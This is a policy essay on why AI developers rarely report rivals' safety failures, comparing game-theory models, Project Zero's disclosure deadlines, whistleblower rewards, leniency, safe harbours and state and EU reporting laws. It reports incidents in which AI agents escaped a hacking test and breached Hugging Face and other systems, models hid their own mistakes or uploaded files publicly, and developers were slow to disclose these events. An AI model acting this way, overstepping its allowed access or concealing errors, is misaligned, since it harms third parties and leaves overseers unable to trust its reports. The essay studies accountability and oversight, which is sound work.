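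Paying regulators for each offender they catch helps only while there are offenders. If enforcement costs 0.5 per developer and catching an offender brings a net reward of 5, enforcement pays only when more than 10% of developers are unsafe, even if every user adopts AI. A more durable solution is for users to refuse AI when the regulator has a bad record. A lax regulator then loses its funding even in a year without offences. This works if enforcement is not too expensive and users can find out how well the regulator is doing. (Bova and colleagues have also modelled the incentives of private auditors.)

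Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators, such as journalists, who can investigate before they advise users or simply guess. Investigating pays when

share of users who listen × chance that a guess is wrong × reputation at stake > cost of investigating.

The reputation at stake is the gain from being right plus the loss from being wrong. If everyone listens and guesses are wrong half the time, an investigation that costs 5 is worthwhile only when more than 10 units of reputation are at stake. When accurate reporting on developers is cheap enough, developers become safe without any regulation, and regulators stop enforcing the rules. If commentators investigate regulators instead, regulation remains necessary. A report from B could matter a great deal because it would make it cheaper for a journalist to start investigating. Balabanova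 and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles in a single round. The simulated commentators investigated more when they had more reputation to gain, as predicted.

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, remove the regulator and allow the media to be wrong. Users can pay for a source that is right 90% of the time, follow a free one that guesses, or ignore both. Only the accurate source gives developers a reason to be safe. From the payoffs in the model, safe development is worthwhile when

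cost of safety < (2 × accuracy − 1) × value of a customer × share of users who follow the accurate source.

If a customer is worth 0.4 and safety costs 0.1, about 31% of users have to pay for accurate information. If safety costs 0.2, the figure is 63%.

The free-rider problem then reappears among users. Once most developers are safe, users stop paying for information and adopt every product, which makes unsafe products profitable again. Users then go back to paying for information, and the cycle repeats. The cycle does not always start, however. Of more than a million starting mixtures of strategies, 38.6% ended with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to adopt AI, although smaller simulated populations with random changes of strategy escaped from this state. *Trust or Check?* (2026) likewise finds that when users trust developers completely, companies can shift increasing risk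 onto them, and it recommends making it cheaper to check.

All of this pressure depends on customers leaving when they learn that a product could harm them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues exclude harm to the rest of society from their model. A's weapons test mainly protects people who aren't its customers, so A might lose very few customers if a newspaper reported that it had skipped the test.

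## How AI developers have reported one another

In the race models, developers that punish their rivals can become common, but real AI developers have publicly reported one another only a handful of times. The true number of reports may be higher, because some may have been made privately.

| When | Who reported on whom | Channel | Apparent cost to the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic on xAI | Public posts | Small, apart from suspicion of their motives |
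| August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic on each other | Test results published by agreement | Staff time, and exposure to the other's tests |
| February to April 2026 | US developers on companies that copy their models | Published statements, a letter to Congress, private exchanges | Small, since reporting protects their business |
| June 2026 | Amazon on Anthropic | The White House | Risk to a very large investment |

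### Public criticism of xAI

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, which explains how a developer tested a new model. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break with the industry's best practices, according to Fortune (2025). Researchers at OpenAI also criticised xAI. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* that one critic had been reluctant to post because they worked for a competitor, and insisted that "it's not about competition".

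These were individual researchers posting in public, which is a much smaller step than a company filing a formal complaint. They needed no inside information, because anyone could see that the report was missing. But they couldn't tell whether xAI had skipped the tests or had run them and not published the results. In the hypothetical, B can detect A's omission only because it also compares the two models' answers.

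Critics also invite scrutiny of their own employers. Fortune's article cited a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which had just found that no major AI company was dealing adequately with the risks of advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent, but the review still found their safety strategies lacking.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

A month later OpenAI and Anthropic each published the results of testing the other's models. According to OpenAI (2025), each company ran its internal safety tests on models the other had released, and each relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI accessed Anthropic's models through the public interface that customers use.

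OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found them very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions designed to provoke false statements, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more mistakes.

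When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it found o3 the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Neither company's models appeared seriously misaligned.

The exercise shows how easily a rival can get such tests wrong. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak scenarios, Claude seemed to do worse than o3, but the two were about equal once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. If OpenAI had reported the raw scores to a regulator, it would have accused Anthropic unfairly. A rival's tests can also be too lenient. For one test, OpenAI replayed conversations its testers had developed to break OpenAI's own models, so the test might have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions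 from the results, partly because each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

The terms removed most of the burdens that B would face. Neither company had to test without permission or reveal a secret source, and each could embarrass the other equally. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run. But the terms limited what the tests could achieve. The models were already on sale, so no result could delay their release, and by the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it described as better in several areas Anthropic had criticised. Such an agreement also can't cover a developer that refuses to take part.

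### What developers tell each other in private

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, runs a private channel for sharing safety information. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a developer's systems, and dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons.

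The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that the Forum's members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols. The update doesn't give figures or identify which members shared information with which. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any member has warned another about a fault in that other member's model, or whether members mostly share what they have learnt about their own models and attackers.

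The agreement's three categories cover flaws, threats and capabilities, but not whether a company kept its promises. B could share a prompt that gets dangerous answers from A's model, but might have no category for reporting that A skipped the test.

The agreement also restricts what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, which include improving a company's own safeguards, tests and response plans but not telling a regulator about another member. The Forum restricts use because it believes companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It therefore advises governments not to design sharing arrangements that trigger a duty to report.

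Confidentiality involves a trade-off. If developers could pass on what others had shared through the Forum, they would share less and might miss useful warnings. But a developer that learns of another's serious failure through the Forum may be less free to report it than if it had discovered the failure alone. Confidential sharing helps developers fix problems that they want to fix, but does much less about a developer that would rather release its model sooner.

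Developers seem more willing to report conduct that costs them money, such as adversarial distillation, which means training a model on large numbers of a rival's outputs in breach of its terms of service. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that this transfers a model's capabilities to the copy without its safeguards. He cited documents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each issued in February 2026, including OpenAI's letter to a House committee. In April, the three companies were using the Forum to share ways to detect distillation by Chinese developers, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary that relies on a Bloomberg report.

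Distillation may well be a safety problem, but it also helps a competitor sell a similar model for less. Each company therefore gains commercially from reporting it, in addition to its small share of the public benefit. Those reported are also outside the Forum, so reporting them doesn't endanger cooperation among its members.

Amazon's report on Fable 5 is harder to explain in this way, because Amazon had invested billions in the company it reported. Both companies belong to the Forum, and a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards is the first kind of information the Forum's agreement covers. Even so, Amazon approached the White House, and that led to government action. A private channel evidently doesn't stop members from going to the government, which has more power to help a member that wants a model withdrawn.

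### How the incidents of 2026 became public

Several AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learnt of these and similar incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies the agents had breached, and AI developers themselves. The brief doesn't list rival developers as a source. Rivals may have given private warnings, but their absence from the list suggests that they did little to bring these incidents to light.

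In the best-documented incident, OpenAI's agents escaped in July while the company was testing how well its models could hack. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The companies give the same dates in their statements.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents compromise part of its systems | Does not know that the agents are its own |
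| 16 | Discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it | |
| 17 | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data are affected |
| 19 | | Receives an alert about its agents, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored |
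| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

The victim, Hugging Face, made the first public report. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by autonomous AI agents and said that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face didn't know whom to accuse, and it couldn't tell whether the attacker had used a commercial model or one whose weights anyone can download.

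OpenAI (2026) stated on 21 July that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That is accurate but incomplete, because OpenAI's later technical report explains that the two companies linked the activity to the attack when they compared evidence. The stolen credentials matched, and Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The attack might have remained unattributed for longer if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

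Safeguards on leading commercial models also made the attack unnecessarily hard to verify. They blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attackers' commands because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. Unlike most victims, a developer investigating a rival's agents could use its own models without those safeguards.

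A disclosure by one developer can also prompt another to look for similar failures. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to discover the intrusions by its own models. OpenAI had not accused Anthropic, but its self-report had some of the effect of a report on a rival, without the legal risk or the suspicion of a commercial motive.

After OpenAI's announcement, executives at other AI companies publicly demanded more details of how the attack had happened, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published the report on 26 August, alongside a separate analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, and that its own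 report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Joining in public pressure takes little effort for each company, but the pressure can only begin once somebody has revealed the incident.

Disclosure was often slower when no victim raised the alarm. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI revealed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In several of them, models had hidden their mistakes or uploaded files to public websites. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two more slow disclosures. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and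 did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

OpenAI has since adopted a procedure for disclosing its own incidents. It intends to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases that involve other companies may take longer, and the company can delay publication for legal or security reasons. Employees can flag a suspected incident and appeal to senior managers if their colleagues decide against disclosure.

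### What stands in the way

The biggest obstacle to reporting in these cases was probably that rivals couldn't see the conduct. The model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Several of the six September incidents happened during training. A rival that tested public models, however carefully, would have missed them all.

OpenAI itself missed chances to stop the attack. Its monitoring raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, but staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. After a second alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, which supplied the test environment with software. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Even a developer with full access can misread such evidence, so a competitor with only rumours or a few odd outputs has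 little chance of making a convincing report.

Even a released model is accessible only on its owner's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that, in the month the joint tests appeared, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. Although the dispute wasn't about safety tests, it shows that a developer can cut off a competitor's access, which a competitor planning to publish unwelcome test results has to consider. A developer that tests a competitor's model without permission must also test it with all its safeguards on, so it may learn little about what the model could do if those safeguards failed.

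Confidentiality also blocks evidence from people who have worked for the target. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so only after journalists revealed the policy's highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise the company. If one of A's former engineers has signed such a clause, B may never hear about the skipped test.

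Developers also seem unsure what competition law allows them to tell one another. Meserole asked for clear guidance on which security information companies can share under competition law and export controls, even though the Forum had already built legal safeguards into its agreement. This uncertainty gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise silence, even if the law would allow the conversation.

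Retaliation is hard to document, because a developer that fears it will keep quiet and probably won't say why. Members of the Forum still have reason to fear it, because they depend on one another for warnings. In the joint tests, each company knew the other was about to publish too, which probably discouraged exaggeration and may have discouraged the harshest criticism.

Readers also suspect a rival's motives, and the critic of Grok who worked for a competitor clearly expected this. Readers who suspected that critic might have been wrong, but they had no way to check.

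### Why Project Zero can report rivals

Google has routinely reported security flaws in its competitors' software for more than a decade. Its Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software, including products from Apple, Microsoft and Samsung. When the team finds one, it sends the details to the company responsible, which then has 90 days to fix it.

The rest of the procedure is largely automatic. Under a policy it has since updated, Google Project Zero (2019) publishes the details 30 days after a fix reaches users if the company meets the deadline. If the company misses it, the team publishes them immediately, although a company that is about to release a fix can get another 14 days. The deadline is only seven days for flaws attackers are already using. If a company refuses to fix a flaw, the team publishes the details along with an assessment of the company's response.

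Google's researchers had previously let the companies decide when to publish. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. A company could delay with little harm to itself, since its customers didn't know the flaw existed.

By July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws, and companies had fixed 95.5% of them in time. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since the team introduced a 14-day extension in February 2015, companies fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 during the extension, or 96.9% in total. The team disclosed the other 60 without a fix. These figures don't show how many fixes would have come without the deadline. But Project Zero found that one company's response became 40% faster over seven years, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy.

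In 2025 Google's Project Zero began to announce the company, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because the team keeps the technical details secret until later. The announcement lets customers see that the company faces a deadline. In Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of these announcements, 57 of the flaws reported in 2026 were closed by 3 November, 54 of them within 90 days. Another 44 were open and within the deadline, and six were overdue.

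Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, which weakens the suspicion of commercial motives. A team that existed to embarrass competitors would have little reason to publish a list on which its employer looks worst. A fixed deadline also leaves the team little room to favour anyone. According to its policy, Google had extended deadlines in only ten of 2,103 cases.

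Project Zero is also in a much better position than a peer punisher in a laboratory experiment. Once the team has found a flaw, it loses almost nothing by publishing it, so its threat to publish is credible even if no regulator acts. Searching for flaws is the expensive part, and Google pays for that in advance by employing the team. Other companies and their customers benefit without contributing, but Google apparently values the result enough to pay anyway. Google also gets part of the benefit directly, because it relies on other companies' software.

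Some AI failures would fit this procedure well. A jailbreak in a released model resembles a software flaw, because another company can demonstrate it and the developer can try to repair it. Developers already know how to report ordinary software flaws. On 6 July 2026, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about a vulnerability that OpenAI's agents had exploited. This was a day after OpenAI discovered how far the agents had got, and 15 days before it told the public about the attack on Hugging Face.

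A skipped safety test can be harder to demonstrate than a software flaw, and its seriousness harder to agree on. Project Zero can examine a product without the maker's help, and a demonstration usually settles whether the flaw exists. The team says it rarely disagrees with a developer about how serious a flaw is. Amazon and Anthropic, however, disagreed about whether Fable 5's answers were dangerous at all, and Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no shared framework with explicit standards for disclosure. When A has skipped a test, B may be unable to show that A skipped it or that the model is dangerous, because the test is what would have established whether the model was dangerous.

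Publication also carries a greater risk. Project Zero argues that disclosing an unfixed flaw seldom helps attackers much, because a working attack usually needs several flaws and much further work. But a prompt that gets weapons instructions from a model might work for anyone who copies it. If the developer has released the model's weights, it can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded. B would have to announce that a problem exists without showing how to exploit it, as Project Zero now does in the first week after reporting a flaw, so readers would have to take more on trust.

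The 90-day deadline would also need to be shorter. A software company that fixes a flaw on the ninetieth day protects its customers from then on and gains nothing lasting from the delay. But if A had 90 days to respond, it could keep its entire six-week lead and run the test afterwards.

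## Rewards, immunity and duties to report, and the false reports they invite

Google pays for Project Zero because it values what the team finds. A developer that would lose by reporting a rival needs another reason to report, and governments can provide one. They can pay rewards for information or offer leniency, which cancels or reduces the penalty for a wrongdoer who reports an offence it took part in. They can also create a safe harbour, which protects good-faith reporting from legal penalties, or impose a duty to report, which makes it an offence to stay silent.

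In the earlier example, a report costs B $15 million but gains it $2 million in reputation, and B bears 1% of any harm. The table shows how much total harm A's omission would have to threaten before B reported it. The $1 million fine is the maximum in California's current law, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Instrument | Effect on B | B reports if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1.3 billion |
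| Reward of 30% of a $1 million fine | Gains $0.3 million | $1.27 billion |
| Leniency | None, because B committed no offence | $1.3 billion |
| Safe harbour that removes $6 million of legal costs | Loses $9 million instead of $15 million | $700 million |
| $1 million fine for silence, with a 10% chance of discovery | Silence costs $0.1 million | $1.29 billion |

With fines this small, rewards and duties hardly affect a company. They may matter more to an individual engineer, for whom $300,000 is a lot of money.

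### Paying for reports

Under the US False Claims Act, a person or organisation that exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined whether such rewards encourage people to expose fraud. They collected 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and read about 800 news articles on each to work out who first exposed it. The companies' own managers or directors exposed 64 of them. The table covers the other 152, divided at July 2002, when Congress tightened the rules on company accounts with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

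| Who exposed the fraud | All cases | Ended before July 2002 | Ended later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 21 | 5 |
| Short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| Journalists and academics | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Auditors | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 6 | 4 |
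| Clients or competitors | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Shareholders | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Law firms | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Clients and competitors together exposed fewer than 5% of the frauds, and mostly small ones. Competitors know the industry and gain from a rival's disgrace, but they rarely see the rival's accounts. Dyck and colleagues estimate that access to inside information made a party 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, and that a direct monetary incentive added 23 points. Some competitors may have secretly tipped off a journalist, in which case the researchers would have credited the newspaper.

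Rewards are easiest to earn in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed seven of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%) and 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14%). The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. In the three cases that had settled, the employees received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Employees needed a large incentive, since 82% of those who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their responsibilities cut.

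The study is less convincing on whether rewards encourage false reports. Dyck and colleagues counted a shareholder lawsuit as frivolous if a court dismissed it or it settled for less than $3 million. By that measure, 13 of 30 lawsuits against healthcare companies were frivolous, compared with 272 of 471 elsewhere. (They give the healthcare figure as 36.7%, but 13 out of 30 is 43%.) With only 30 healthcare cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. Shareholder lawsuits are also only indirect evidence about employees who report in the hope of a reward.

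The results suggest that a reward would be more likely to draw reports from A's own engineers than from B. No client or competitor exposed any of the 17 healthcare frauds, although companies can also bring claims under the False Claims Act. An engineer who knows that A skipped the test might go straight to the regulator for a reward, and the regulator would then not need B's less certain evidence. The Act might apply directly if A sold its model to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had run the test.

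A share of the money recovered is a poor reward for preventing a disaster. If B's report makes A run the test before release, nobody suffers a loss, and there may be nothing to recover except a fine. A reporter paid this way may also gain by waiting for the damage to grow. A fixed payment for information that leads a regulator to correct a serious failure would avoid both problems, but the government would have to fund it.

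### Leniency for partners in an offence

Competition authorities use leniency against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Suppose firms X and Y run a cartel that will bring each another 20 units of profit if nobody discovers it. The authority has a 20% chance of discovering it without help, in which case each firm loses the profit and pays a fine of 50. Staying silent is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6 to each firm. Without leniency, a firm that reported the cartel would pay 50, so neither would report.

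Now suppose the first firm to report pays no fine and the other pays the full fine. If both rush to report, each has an even chance of being first.

| | Y stays silent | Y reports |
|---|---|---|
| X stays silent | X gets 6, Y gets 6 | X gets −50, Y gets 0 |
| X reports | X gets 0, Y gets −50 | X gets −25, Y gets −25 |

If the firms trust each other, they can both stay silent. But X does better by reporting if it thinks Y is more than about 19% likely to report. Leniency therefore works by making partners suspicious of each other. It also depends on the authority's ability to find cartels without their help. If the chance of such discovery were 40%, silence would be worth −8 to each firm even if the other also stayed silent, so each would report whatever it expected the other to do.

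It is hard to measure whether leniency works, because nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, instead models how the number of cartels discovered should change after leniency begins. If leniency helps to expose cartels, discoveries should rise at first. If it also deters them, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller applied the model to 20 years of US cases, spanning the government's major strengthening of its leniency programme in 1993, and the results were consistent with better detection and deterrence.

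Other evidence is mixed. Steffen Brenner found no sign that the European Commission's 1996 programme made collusion harder, though the data ended in 2003, soon after an important revision of the programme. Laboratory experiments generally find that leniency leads to fewer cartels, but in some of them the surviving cartels charge higher prices. Much of the theory also assumes that the authority keeps searching for cartels as hard as before, but it may search less once confessions start to arrive.

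The larger difficulty for AI safety is that leniency rewards a partner in the offence, and B had no part in A's decision to skip the test. B has no penalty to escape, so the offer gives it no reason to report. Leniency would help if several developers had secretly agreed to weaken their tests, or if an evaluator had agreed to hide a bad result. A regulator could also forgive B's unrelated failures in return for evidence against A, but that would give the developers with the most to hide the strongest reason to accuse others.

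### Safe harbour and the aviation system

The best-known safe harbour for safety reports is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

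The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, took over collecting the reports. It removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its database.

A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it another way. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people are willing to use it. But because people choose what to report, the reports don't show how common each kind of mistake is.

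The immunity sometimes also produces reports about other people. If two aircraft nearly collide, both crews have a reason to write to NASA, and each will describe what the other did. Neither crew has to report first to get immunity, unlike a member of a cartel. But a pilot who only sees someone else make a mistake gains nothing from the immunity, because they have no violation of their own to excuse.

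Removing names also means a report can warn other pilots but can't lead to action against a particular pilot. This suits an industry trying to learn from honest mistakes. It wouldn't help B, whose report is useful only if the regulator knows which developer skipped the test.

Proposals for AI have mostly followed the aviation model and focused on self-reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper from the think tank IAPS, suggests protecting developers from legal liability that arises from their participation in a reporting scheme. Developers might also pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considers reports from a wider range of people, including users, victims and anyone else who knows about an incident. It draws lessons from nine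 reporting systems in safety-critical industries and examines, among other choices, whether the agency that receives reports should also be a regulator.

A safe harbour for reports about rivals would need different terms. It would have to protect the reporting developer from claims under defamation law, competition law and the rival's terms of use, and it still couldn't stop the rival from refusing to do business with that developer.

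### What the law requires now

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models before it causes harm. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that existing federal rules apply only to particular consequences. For example, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. States and the European Union require more disclosure.

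| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 for the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Developers must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
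| Deadline for imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the Act |
| Specific protection for reporters | Employees who handle safety risks | None | Employees who handle safety risks, plus wider protection against retaliation | People who learn of a violation through their work |

None of these laws requires B to report A. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits the reporting duty to incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", meaning the developer's own. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the Illinois law, lists annual independent audits and incident reports among developers' duties, but no duty to report a competitor. The EU's duty also falls on the company that provides the model.

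California and New York do allow reports about others. Both laws require the state to set up a channel through which "a frontier developer or a member of the public" can report a critical safety incident. California's is already open. Its reports are confidential, according to the state emergency services office's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the law exempts them from public records requests. B could therefore use California's channel without immediately revealing itself to A.

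It is less certain that anyone would read B's report. Under both laws, officials "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. Read literally, this would require officials to review B's report about A, because B is a developer. But legislators probably had self-reports in mind, and an official might treat B as a member of the public.

A skipped test is not a critical safety incident in either state. The term covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophe that has happened, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A's omission might still be illegal in California, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and forbids misleading statements about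 either. B could write to the attorney general, who enforces these rules, but the law gives outsiders no dedicated channel for such complaints.

Even the incidents of 2026 may have fallen below the threshold. According to GovAI, California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not have to be reported. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the definition in any of the three states. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged its disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But it is unclear whether the AI Act required the report, because the Act's definition of a serious incident centres on outcomes such as death, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure.

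The AI Act is more open to complaints from other companies. Any person or company with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to a national market surveillance authority, though these authorities mainly supervise finished AI systems rather than the models behind them. A company that builds a product on another company's model may complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, so B could file a formal complaint about A if it used A's model in a product. B would have to give reasons and evidence.

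### Who is protected

These laws protect individuals who report their employer. In California, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the authorities that the developer's own activities pose a catastrophic danger or break the law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, early drafts of the bill also covered contractors, board members and all other employees. Legislators narrowed the definition in early September 2025.

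If B's engineers discover A's omission and B orders them to keep quiet, SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't apply, because the danger comes from A's activities rather than B's. California's general whistleblower law may cover them, since it protects employees who disclose violations of the law and isn't limited to safety staff. But it only protects the engineers from B, and doesn't protect B itself.

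The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same definition of a covered employee. Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations of the new law. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also cover former employees and independent contractors, but AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that its coverage goes no further. The law would help A's former engineer speak to the authorities, but it would not help B do so.

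### Would a duty to report rivals work?

A legislature could require B to report what it knows about A. This would in effect create a metanorm by law, since B would face a penalty for failing to report an offender. Professional rules in medicine and law already contain such duties.

Dyck and colleagues' study gives some evidence that duties can work. The share of exposed frauds that auditors brought to light rose from 6% to 24% after new accounting standards and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made them more responsible for finding fraud. The same Act gave employees more protection against dismissal, yet their share fell from 18% to 13%. The study can't separate the effects of the many reforms of 2002, and the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen had just frightened other auditors. Still, responsibility for finding fraud seems to have influenced auditors more than protection from dismissal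 influenced employees.

Unlike an auditor, who is paid to examine a client's accounts, B is not paid to examine A, so it could escape a duty to report by learning less. If B's lawyers warn that each comparison with A's model might create an obligation to report, B may stop making comparisons. The duty would also be difficult to enforce, because a regulator would have to prove that B had recognised the omission.

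A strict duty to report can instead produce too many reports. US banks must report suspicious transactions, and the law protects them from customer lawsuits for doing so. They file millions of these reports a year. The economist Előd Takáts compared this to crying wolf. He argued that if fines for missing a criminal are too high, banks report anyone who looks slightly unusual, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter.

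In a policy brief, GovAI recommends extending developers' existing duties instead. Developers would have to report near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases would require an independent investigation, and developers would have to preserve specified data. GovAI also proposes trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

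These changes would have covered many of the 2026 incidents, and better records would make it harder for a developer to hide a failure from investigators. GovAI also proposed more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. With these, Hugging Face would have known whom to accuse. But a skipped test might still not count as a near miss if nothing has gone wrong yet, and B would still have no duty to report it.

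### When most reports are false

Making reporting easier or more profitable may also attract mistaken and dishonest reports. Suppose 5% of model releases are unsafe, and people report 80% of the unsafe releases and 10% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 releases, the 50 unsafe ones lead to 40 reports and the 950 safe ones lead to 95, so only 40 of the 135 reports the regulator receives, or about 30%, are true. Most of the reports are false, even though an unsafe release is eight times as likely to be reported as a safe one, because there are so many more safe releases.

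The number of false reports matters most when the regulator can't investigate every report. The next table assumes that it can investigate 50 reports, chooses them at random and always discovers the truth. In the second case, a reward brings in more reports, both true and false. In the third, a screening rule discourages most false reports and a few true ones.

| | True reports | False reports | Share that are true | Unsafe releases found |
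|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 95 | 30% | 15 |
| With a reward | 48 | 190 | 20% | 10 |
| With screening | 35 | 19 | 65% | 32 |

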